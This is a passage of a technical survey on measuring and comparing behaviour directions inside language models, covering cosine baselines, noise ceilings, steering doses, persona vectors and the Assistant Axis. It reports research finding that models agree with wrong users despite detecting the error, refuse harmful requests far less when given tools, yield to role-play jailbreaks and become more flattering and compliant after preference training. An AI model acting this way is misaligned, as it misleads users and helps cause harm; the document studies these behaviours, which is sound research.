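*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, by Park and colleagues, argues that the correct cosines between directions can't be determined from a model's behaviour. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix *A*, and the context embeddings by the inverse transpose of *A*, can change the cosines but leaves the model's output probabilities the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also sets out this argument.

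Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product", which makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently, as a word's language and grammatical gender can. In practice they estimate it from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits this approach with putting probing and steering into a single geometry. However, it makes perpendicularity partly a matter of definition. It would be circular to assume that sycophancy and refusal can vary independently, choose an inner product on that basis, and then report that they are perpendicular. The inner product is also derived from the output layer, whereas most behaviour directions come from the middle of the network.

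*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out more generally which measurements stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve angles, but stretching some axes more than others does not. The paper also points out that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of numbers. When activations change from *h* to *Ah*, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, while a probe *w* must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w* to keep giving the same scores. Taking the cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore assumes an inner product.

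Cosines between directions inside the attention mechanism have no fixed meaning, because one can stretch the query vectors and shrink the key vectors to match without changing what the model computes. This rescaling does not affect the residual stream, so ordinary cosines there are defensible as long as their exact values are not treated as intrinsic to the model. The correlation between two probes' scores does not depend on the choice of coordinates, since *w*ᵀΣ*w*′ stays the same when *w* and Σ are both transformed correctly, but it does depend on the choice of prompts.

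### What counts as a large cosine

In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero, and by this standard nearly any reported overlap is statistically significant.

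Behaviour directions are not random draws from the whole space, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. The noise in a difference of means lies mostly along those high-variance directions, so two unrelated differences of means can resemble each other simply because they share them. A label-permutation test accounts for this. It shuffles the labels, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", across the examples, recomputes the directions and their cosine, and repeats this hundreds of times. The real cosine should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones.

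Pandey (2026) used such a test in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* to compare directions for sycophancy and lying. The sycophancy prompts had the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?", and the direction was the average activation for wrong answers minus the average for right ones. The lying direction came from false and true statements that the model had to classify. Each direction used 200 pairs of prompts on different facts.

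| Model | Cosine | 95th percentile after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.38 |

All six cosines exceed their baselines, the 95th percentile of cosines obtained with shuffled labels, but some only narrowly. Llama's cosine of 0.44 is 0.06 above its baseline and would be below the baseline for Gemma or Qwen2.5 1.5B. Gemma has a higher cosine than Qwen3 8B but a smaller margin over its baseline. If the directions were random in 4,096 dimensions, 0.44 would be about 28 standard deviations from zero. Baselines of 0.30 to 0.50 are roughly what one would expect from random vectors in 10 to 45 dimensions, rather than thousands.

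Even a cosine that passes this test may reflect how the researcher designed the contrast. Pandey's sycophancy direction comes from comparing prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, not from comparing responses that agree with responses that don't. We should expect it to overlap with a direction for false statements, since both separate falsehoods from truths. The interventions support this reading. Projecting the direction out of Gemma 2 27B made the model agree with wrong users 100% of the time, up from 10.5%, which makes sense if the direction carries the information that the user is wrong.

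This is close to Pandey's own conclusion that models detect the error and agree anyway. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, provide further evidence. Pandey ranked the heads by how strongly they wrote to the residual stream in each task and compared the top of the two rankings. Across twelve models, 40–87% of the top heads appeared in both, far more than expected by chance. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%.

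Pandey also built a direction for agreement with opinions that have no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The top heads for this task overlapped heavily with those for the other two tasks, but the cosine between its direction and each of theirs was below 0.14 in every model tested. A low cosine between two behaviour directions therefore does not show that separate parts of the model produce the behaviours.

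Pandey's study also found asymmetric causal effects in Mistral 7B. Projecting out the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 14%, but projecting out the sycophancy direction increased the measured effect on the lying task by 11%. After DPO training against sycophancy, the same two operations reduced sycophancy by 22% and the lying effect by 18%. The second effect had reversed sign, although a probe trained on sycophancy transferred to lying about as well as before. The causal effect of the sycophancy direction also differed between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have the same base weights but different post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, and the effect of projecting out the direction grew from 10.5 to 27 percentage points, although the number of shared top heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72.

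Earlier studies had found little overlap between sycophancy and truth. Pandey traces part of the disagreement to method, reporting that full probe vectors for sycophancy and lying have a cosine of only about 0.1. Pandey suggests that probes pick up details specific to each task, while differences of means keep the shared part. But probes also shrink the high-variance directions that raise the shuffled baseline, so some of the shared part may be less meaningful than it looks. Either way, cosines of 0.1 and 0.7 between sycophancy and lying can both be correct, depending on how the directions are computed.

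A shared comparison set can also make two directions look more similar than they are. Suppose a researcher finds the sycophancy direction by subtracting the average activation on neutral examples from the average on sycophantic ones, and finds the refusal direction by subtracting the same neutral average from the average on refusals. If the three averages are perpendicular and equally long, they can be written as (1, 0, 0) for sycophancy, (0, 1, 0) for refusal and (0, 0, 1) for neutral. The two directions are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine is 0.5 only because both subtract the neutral average. Separate neutral sets drawn from the same kind of text would not help, because their averages would be nearly identical, so each behaviour needs a comparison set matched to its own examples.

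### How well a direction agrees with itself

Noise can also make a cosine too low. A direction estimated from a limited number of examples differs somewhat from one estimated from fresh examples of the same behaviour. The cosine between two such estimates is the noise ceiling. If it is only 0.6 for the sycophancy direction, it would be unreasonable to expect a cosine of 0.9 between that direction and any other.

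Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for differences of means. Take *n* examples of each class, split them in half and compute the direction from each half. The expected cosine between the two results is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions and ρ is the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. With 512 examples per class and 4,096 dimensions, the expected self-agreement is 0.22 for ρ = 3, 0.76 for ρ = 10 and 0.97 for ρ = 30. More examples help, but ρ matters more because the formula squares it.

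For refusal, the separation is large. Varshney measured values of ρ between 33 and 61 at six layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. The two halves agreed at 0.978 to 0.994, within 0.001 of the values given by the formula. Sycophancy and deliberation may each be harder to separate from their opposites than harmful requests are from harmless ones, which also differ in subject matter, so the ceilings for sycophancy and deliberation could be much lower.

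When noise in the two estimates is independent, the ceiling also provides a correction:

$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat u,\hat v)}{\sqrt{r_u\, r_v}}$$

Here *û* and *v̂* are the estimated directions, *u* and *v* are the directions that unlimited data would give, and *r* is the self-agreement of each estimate. If the measured cosine is 0.45 and both estimates have a self-agreement of 0.6, the corrected cosine is 0.75. The correction is slightly too large if *r* comes from half-sized samples, because the full samples are less noisy. When self-agreement is very low, the correction mostly magnifies noise.

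The right ceiling depends on the comparison. Varshney examined an earlier report that the refusal direction survives quantisation, the storing of a model's weights at lower precision, with a cosine of 0.996. The earlier report does not give the number of prompts. With enough of them, two estimates from the same unquantised model would be expected to agree about that well, so the figure gives little basis for calling the match good or bad. In Varshney's own experiment, 8-bit quantisation gave a cosine of 0.9999, which could exceed the split-half ceiling of 0.98 because both directions came from the same prompts and so shared most of their noise. At 4 bits the cosine was 0.965, while separate estimates of the 4-bit model's direction agreed with each other at 0.980, with a spread of 0.005. Quantisation had therefore detectably rotated the direction, even though most people would call 0.965 excellent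 agreement.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) applied noise ceilings to refusal in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models harmful requests, either as ordinary conversation or in a setting where the model could use software tools to carry them out, for example by sending an email. The models refused much less often with tools. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 94% of requests refused to 10%. The researchers then built a harm axis from harmful and benign requests, and a refusal axis from harmful requests that the model refused and ones it complied with.

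The cosine between the harm and refusal axes was 0.76 to 0.97 of its ceiling across the models. A value of 1 would mean that the two axes differ no more than repeated estimates of the same axis do, so they are close to parallel in most of the models. On that basis, the researchers used the harm axis in place of the refusal axis, which they often couldn't estimate because the models refused almost every harmful request in conversation.

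However, their other results show that two nearly parallel axes can correspond to very different behaviour. Models refused less with tools available than in conversation, even when the request's projection onto the harm axis was the same. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm projections, the refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. Refusal therefore depends on more than the harm axis, and an intervention that changes one may not change the other by a predictable amount.

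Rodríguez and colleagues also compared the harm axis from conversation with the harm axis from tool use. The cosines ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, with ceilings between 0.94 and 0.99. The lowest cosine, 0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B, is much too high for random directions and much too low for two noisy copies of one direction. Without both reference points, it could be described as either "almost unrelated" or "significantly aligned". The statistical overlap is much stronger, as that model's conversational harm axis separated harmful from benign tool requests with an AUROC of 0.81, not far below the 0.89 for the axis built on tool requests.

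The two harm axes also appear to depend on different neurons. Seven of the models don't use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. In all seven, disabling the neurons most specific to one setting weakened the harm projection in that setting more than disabling the other setting's neurons did. The same experiment with attention heads gave inconsistent results.

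Shifts in activations along a direction should also be compared with shifts along random directions. Moving from conversation to tools shifted the average activation along the harm axis by 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations, but this was typical of the shifts along 400 random directions, falling between the 26th and 60th percentiles. The shift alone therefore doesn't show that models perceive the requests as less harmful. The same comparison is needed for an RLHF direction built from the shift between two checkpoints. If preference training moves activations along the sycophancy direction, researchers should check whether it moves them further that way than along a typical direction.

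### Why directions from different models have no direct cosine

We can't compute a cosine between a direction from a residual stream with 4,096 numbers per token and one from a stream with 3,584, because their entries don't match up. When the widths are equal, we can compute the cosine, but it still isn't meaningful across separately trained models. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 4,096 numbers per token, but the seventeenth number in one has no connection with the seventeenth in the other, because each model developed its own coordinates during training from a different random start.

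Yao and colleagues conclude that comparing directions from different spaces requires an explicit map between the spaces, even when the dimensions agree. For example, a model with two-dimensional activations might have the sycophancy direction (0.6, 0.8). Rotating all its activations by 90° and adjusting its weights to compensate produces a copy that writes exactly the same text but has the sycophancy direction (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two directions is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 even though the models behave identically, and any other value would be just as uninformative. Successive checkpoints of one model are the exception, and their directions can be compared without a map.

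Researchers can compare models indirectly, using only quantities calculated within each one. They can measure the cosines among the sycophancy, refusal, deliberation and RLHF directions in each model, then compare the resulting tables. Rotating a model's activation space leaves its table unchanged. Pandey's results are a small example of this kind of comparison. In models from several companies, sycophancy overlaps with lying but not with opinion agreement, although we cannot tell whether the sycophancy directions themselves match across models. Four directions give only six cosines, so two tables may look alike by chance. Each cosine also needs its own baseline and ceiling, because 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in another may represent the same overlap if noise is greater in the first.

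The models must also be compared at corresponding layers. Since they differ in depth, researchers usually match layers by the fraction of the way through the network. Sadeghi and Becker used layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, all about 44% of the way through. Pandey found that the overlap between sycophancy and lying peaked at 50–80% of the depth in models from four families. But two models may not have reached the same stage of processing at the same fraction. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the conversational and tool-use harm axes diverged with depth in most of their models, while in the two Qwen models they separated midway and then partly converged again. They left out the first 30% of each network because estimates of the same direction agreed too poorly there. Comparing models across their whole depth is safer than comparing them at a single layer, especially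 since Bajwa and Poesio report that the best layer for steering can come well before the best one for detection.

### Making steering doses comparable

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same push when comparing causal effects across models, because their activations can be on very different scales. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average variance of a coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A step of length 5 would be enormous for Llama and barely noticeable for Gemma.

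The simplest remedy is to scale the step to the length of the activation:

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\, w$$

With *a* = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activation. This scaling removes the units, but the same *a* can still have different effects in different models, because a few coordinates with huge values can make an activation very long without having much to do with the behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker had to use values of *a* one-tenth as large in Gemma as in the other two models.

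Another option is to measure the dose in class gaps. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour to the position of the average example with it. In the toy example at the start, the average projection was 6.8 for sycophantic responses and 1.8 for honest ones, so one unit would be a step of 5. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of unit for honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The unit has a clear meaning for a behaviour's own direction, but it is less natural for an RLHF direction because the gap could be the distance between two checkpoints or between preferred and rejected responses, and these distances may be very different.

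Sadeghi and Becker's main comparison matches all directions by how much steering disrupts the model. They measured disruption as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering on neutral Wikipedia sentences. This prevents a direction from looking effective merely because it damages the model more. They acknowledge that equal disruption on Wikipedia sentences does not ensure equal disruption elsewhere.

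Testing one steering strength is not enough, whatever unit it is measured in. Varshney steered Qwen2.5 1.5B towards refusal on harmless prompts, scaling the steering vector in proportion to the activation's length. At a coefficient of 1 the model refused nearly everything, but at 4 the automatic classifier counted no refusals. The most likely reason may be that the model had stopped producing coherent responses, though Varshney did not check the quality of the text. A researcher who tested only the larger coefficient would have concluded that the refusal direction suppresses refusal.

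### Carrying a direction from one model to another

To compare the directions themselves, one needs a map from one model's activations to the other's. The usual method is to run both models on the same texts, record both sets of activations, and fit a matrix *M* and an offset *b* that predict one from the other:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

A steering vector *v* is a difference between two activations, so the map's offset cancels and *v* becomes *Mv*. A probe *w* from model A scores A's activations, so using it on model B requires first mapping B's activations into A's space with a second map, fitted from B to A, and then applying the probe. This is equivalent to multiplying *w* by the transpose of the second map.

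Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between all six ordered pairs of their three models, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts unrelated to the behaviours. Using unrelated texts matters because a matrix with millions of adjustable entries could line up almost any two sets of directions if it were fitted to them. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. For an "unknown" direction, which separates questions a model can answer from ones it can't, the probes kept 89–96% of their performance, and the steering vectors kept 30–79% of their effect on the target model's uncertain wrong answers.

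These numbers are good evidence that models from different companies represent some properties in corresponding ways, but weaker evidence that the correspondence is closer for reading a property than for changing it. The target models' own probes were nearly perfect, which made it hard for transferred probes to look bad. On a scale that corrects for this, the transferred probes kept 65–79% and still beat steering in nine of twelve cases. However, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts considerably worse than neutral ones, so some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps.

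Other work has transferred vectors between models of one family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a response from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models. It converted them with a map fitted between the models' output vectors for tokens, so it needed no activations. In most cases the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals. This method requires the models to share a vocabulary, so it is less suitable for comparing families.

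*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steers larger models with vectors from smaller ones, but its formula adds the map's offset to the transferred vector, so even a vector of zeros would steer the larger model. Part of any effect could therefore come from the offset, which is the same for every behaviour. A fair test would include steering with the offset alone as a control.

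Some researchers restrict the map to a rotation, known as an orthogonal Procrustes map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses one to steer a model with another model's word vectors, and tests it on words that were not used to fit the map. A rotation is less flexible, so it is less able to create an artificial match, and it transfers steering vectors and probes in the same way. It also preserves all cosines, so if two models differed only by a rotation, their tables of within-model cosines would be identical. A large difference between the tables would rule that out without fitting a map.

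A map makes it possible to calculate the cosine between one model's transferred RLHF direction and another model's own. The result would need a baseline from transferred random directions and a ceiling that accounts for errors in both the map and the directions. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. With maps of that quality, a low cosine between two companies' RLHF directions could mean that their preference training did different things, or that the map doesn't capture the part of the space where the directions lie.

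## What preference training adds and what the base model already had

Researchers can compare successive checkpoints of one model without mapping one checkpoint's activations onto another's, so they can check whether post-training creates behaviour directions or uses existing ones. A sycophancy vector extracted from the base model should still affect the chat model if post-training moves the model along an existing direction, but should have little effect if post-training creates that direction.

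*Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an informal 2023 blog post, compares difference-of-means vectors for sycophancy, agreeableness, power-seeking and other behaviours from Llama 2 7B and its RLHF-trained chat version. In the earliest layers, the base and chat vectors for each behaviour had a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity then fell, and for some behaviours it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11, after which the two models' vectors diverged. The post describes a day's work and gives no noise ceiling, but the high similarities suggest that chat training kept a good part of these directions.

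*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses the same idea in a formal model, in which pretraining supplies a fixed set of circuits and post-training only changes which circuits handle which queries. The paper assumes this in order to study preference data, so the formal model isn't evidence about real language models.

### The Assistant Axis

A base model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Post-training teaches it to play the helpful AI Assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates this character from the others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

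Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model then sorted the responses by whether they adopted the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the responses that didn't adopt the role, then averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in the remaining responses to get role vectors. They averaged full and partial responses separately, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

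They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the role vectors are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, with average *r̄*, the first component is the unit vector that maximises the spread of their projections:

$$p_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert p\rVert = 1}\; \sum_i \left[(r_i - \bar r)\cdot p\right]^2$$

The second component does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the first component ran from bohemians, bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The default Assistant, recorded on the same questions without a role, was only 3% of the way in from one end of this range. On the next nine components, it was 27–50% of the way in from the nearer end.

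Lu and colleagues compared components across models by taking the cosine of every role vector with the component within each model, then correlating these lists between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs that included Gemma. Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to those of the other two models. With hundreds of roles in each list, the agreement on the first component is unlikely to be chance. Writing style could explain some of it, though, because the role vectors average over the words of the response, and a model's word choice changes with the role it plays.

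The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the fully adopted roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using this difference rather than the first component because the first component of another model may not separate the Assistant from other characters.

Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. One test used 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, the models often stopped identifying as an AI. In the economist role, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma invented non-human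 ones more often. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis also affects compliance with harmful requests. Jailbreaks that gave the model a villainous role succeeded 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same requests without the role. Steering towards the Assistant clearly lowered the success rate. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so steering along this axis differs from steering along a refusal direction.

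Ordinary conversation moves models along the axis too. In simulated chats, coding and writing tasks kept them near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI drew them away. Lu and colleagues limited this drift with "activation capping", which changes an activation *h* only when its projection onto the axis *v* falls below a threshold τ:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

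With a threshold of 4, an activation with a projection of 1 moves three units towards the Assistant, and one with a projection of 6 doesn't move. At the best settings tested, capping activations in several layers at once cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of the models' abilities.

### Is the Assistant Axis an RLHF direction?

The axis is a natural candidate for the RLHF direction because one end of it is the character that post-training is meant to produce. However, Lu and colleagues compared prompts within a finished model, rather than a model before and after preference training. Their result therefore combines the effects of SFT, preference training and anything else that shaped the Assistant, and the axis alone can't separate them.

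Part of the axis also seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the role analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, running the base model on the chat model's responses because a base model doesn't reliably follow role prompts. The components were nearly identical to the chat model's, so the base model already represented the difference between a consultant's answer and a bard's in much the same way. This doesn't show that it would use the same components when writing in character itself.

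A steering test partly addresses that gap. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned more traits like friendly and kind. So the direction already affected the base models' output in a way related to helpfulness, but the characters were human.

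Anthropic's summary of the research describes the axes of the base and post-trained models as very similar. According to the paper's interpretation, the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. On either account, calling the axis "the RLHF direction" would wrongly attribute to preference training much that was already in the base model.

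### Projecting a training shift onto a persona vector

A persona vector isolates one trait, whereas the Assistant Axis combines many. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Chen and colleagues (2025) for computing one. One prompt tells the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and a second tells it to do the opposite. A judge model removes responses that are incoherent or don't fit their prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two remaining sets of responses.

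Chen and colleagues used these vectors to monitor fine-tuning. The idea is to project the training shift onto the persona vector, scaled to length one:

$$s = v_{\text{shift}}\cdot \frac{v_{\text{trait}}}{\lVert v_{\text{trait}}\rVert}$$

A positive *s* predicts that the fine-tuned model will show more of the trait, and a negative *s* predicts less. In the toy examples from earlier sections, the training shift was (3, 0) and the sycophancy direction was (0.6, 0.8), so the projection is 1.8. The average gap between honest and sycophantic responses was 5, so training would have moved the model about a third of the way towards sycophancy, even if nobody intended it.

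Lu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that post-training pushes a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses persona vectors to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code gives the model a broadly "evil" character. If the direction for that character already exists, the narrow training only has to push the model along it.

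The projection doesn't show whether the trait is the main change from training. If the first coordinate represents sycophancy, shifts of (3, 0) and (3, 100) have the same projection onto the sycophancy direction, even though most of the second shift is in the other coordinate. Like any average, the projection also misses changes that differ from prompt to prompt.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

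Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four persona vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Base models aren't trained to follow a system prompt, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who might be malicious or eager to agree, and had the model write what Alex would do in a given situation.

Vectors that could steer the model appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The representations may have formed even earlier, but the earlier checkpoints wrote too incoherently for the method to work. The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was only beginning to emerge when pretraining ended.

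At the earliest usable checkpoints, a persona vector had a cosine of about 0.3 with its counterpart from the end of pretraining, and this rose steadily as training went on. The early vectors could still steer the finished Instruct model towards their traits, though later ones generally worked better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training builds the directions from scratch. But it doesn't show that the direction stayed the same, because the early vector partly overlaps with the final one. At a cosine of 0.3, the two are about 73° apart, and moving the activation ten units along the early vector also moves it three units along the final one. That component could account for some or all of the effect.

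The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, an open model with different training data, except that vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the Instruct version.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the same base-model vectors to the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 to find out what each later stage did. SFT weakened only the impolite vector's effect. DPO removed much of the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and the last round of reinforcement learning changed little. They conclude that post-training only adjusts the "volume" of traits formed in pretraining.

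But the volume they measured is how much steering raises a trait above the model's normal level, not how sycophantic the model is to begin with. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made the same model abandon correct answers far more often. Both results can be true, because a model that already agrees too much may have less room to become more agreeable under steering.

### What each training stage contributes

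Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at every training stage in three open models. Their first test checks whether a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, sometimes with an invented citation. In the second, the user gives an opinion before asking for the model's, so a neutral model would agree 50% of the time. The third measures excessive validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's premises in replies to people seeking advice.

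| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
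| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came from the final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The base models' scores are less reliable because many of their responses were malformed and had to be filtered out.

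The measured effect of preference training on sycophancy depends heavily on the test. For Olmo 3, DPO added 3.3 points on Yang and colleagues' first test and 20 on Blank and colleagues' simpler one, where the user just insists that the answer is wrong. Neither test alone is enough to conclude that preference training does or doesn't cause sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues also projected the training data onto each model's sycophancy direction. SFT and preference data had similar average projections in two of the three models, and SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, so they conclude that most exposure to sycophancy happens during SFT. That conclusion depends partly on whether the direction measures sycophancy, and the highest-scoring datasets included maths problems about a Mr. Johnson and his cows, which aren't sycophantic in any ordinary sense. The comparison also treats the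 two kinds of training alike, but DPO on a pair of equally sycophantic responses doesn't push the model toward or away from sycophancy, even if the pair's average projection is high.

The difference between preferred and rejected responses is therefore the better guide to what DPO teaches. It was positive along both the finished models' sycophancy directions, as described earlier, and the direction extracted from each base model. The preference data favoured a direction that existed before any post-training, although the models' behaviour didn't always change to match.

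Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether such differences predict what a model learns. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data, then trained an SAE and grouped features that tend to be active together into clusters. For each cluster, they measured how much more often it was active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Then they ran DPO and checked how the model's own responses had changed. The differences in the data explained about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² = 0.58).

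This is good evidence that DPO mostly changes how often a model uses features it already has. However, an SAE can only represent changes in terms of the features it has learned, so the test could have missed a new feature if DPO had created one.

DPO strengthened some features that the model's developers would not have wanted. The model used more bold text, emojis and tables, became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and flattered users who proposed speculative physics theories. General sycophancy was already high after SFT, and DPO changed it only slightly. When Bhalla and colleagues altered the training to stop the model learning one kind of formatting, the other kinds usually became less common too, so even these simple habits were linked.

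Bhalla and colleagues also showed that preference training can be used to move a model along an existing direction. They extracted a "playful" vector from the SFT model using Chen and colleagues' method, then changed the DPO reward to include a term favouring responses that lay further along it. The more weight they gave this term, the more playful the trained model became. The same approach did little to reduce sycophancy, which they attribute to the preference data containing few clearly sycophantic responses outside physics.

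### Changes in spread, and the need for a control

Training can also change how much activations vary along a direction while barely changing their average. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found this for political partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a probe on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the probe separated Republicans from Democrats with an AUROC of 0.935. Tam then ran 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", through the base and Instruct models and projected their activations onto the probe's direction.

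| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest projection | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest projection | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The average moved only 0.068 towards the Republican end, but the standard deviation fell by more than two thirds. The base model had continued a prompt about the Heritage Foundation in the organisation's own voice, while the Instruct model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. An RLHF direction built from the average shift would miss most of this change.

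Tam argues that alignment training leaves the partisan direction intact but cuts its connection to the output. Adding partisan SAE features to the base model made its text more partisan, while adding them to the Instruct model left its answers balanced. But the connection can't be cut completely, because steering the Instruct model along the full probe direction did change its political stance in Tam's earlier work. The base model may also represent partisanship along a somewhat different direction, since the probe was trained only on the Instruct model. Llama 3.1's post-training alternated SFT and DPO over several rounds, so the difference between the two models can't be attributed to preference training alone.

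Another possible explanation is that the Instruct model's activations became more alike in general. It used only 244 different SAE features across the 84 prompts, compared with 706 for the base model. If the spread shrank just as much along directions unrelated to politics, we could learn little about partisanship from the compression.

An independent analysis of two open models, Olmo 3 7B and talkie-1930-13b, shows how much such a control can matter. The analyst compared prompts describing an emergency with neutral prompts of the same length, and did the same for several other contrasts, such as whether the model was being monitored. The distance between the average activations for the two sets of prompts grew considerably from the base model to the final one. For emergencies it grew by a factor of 2.76, which looked like evidence that post-training had strengthened the model's response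 to them.

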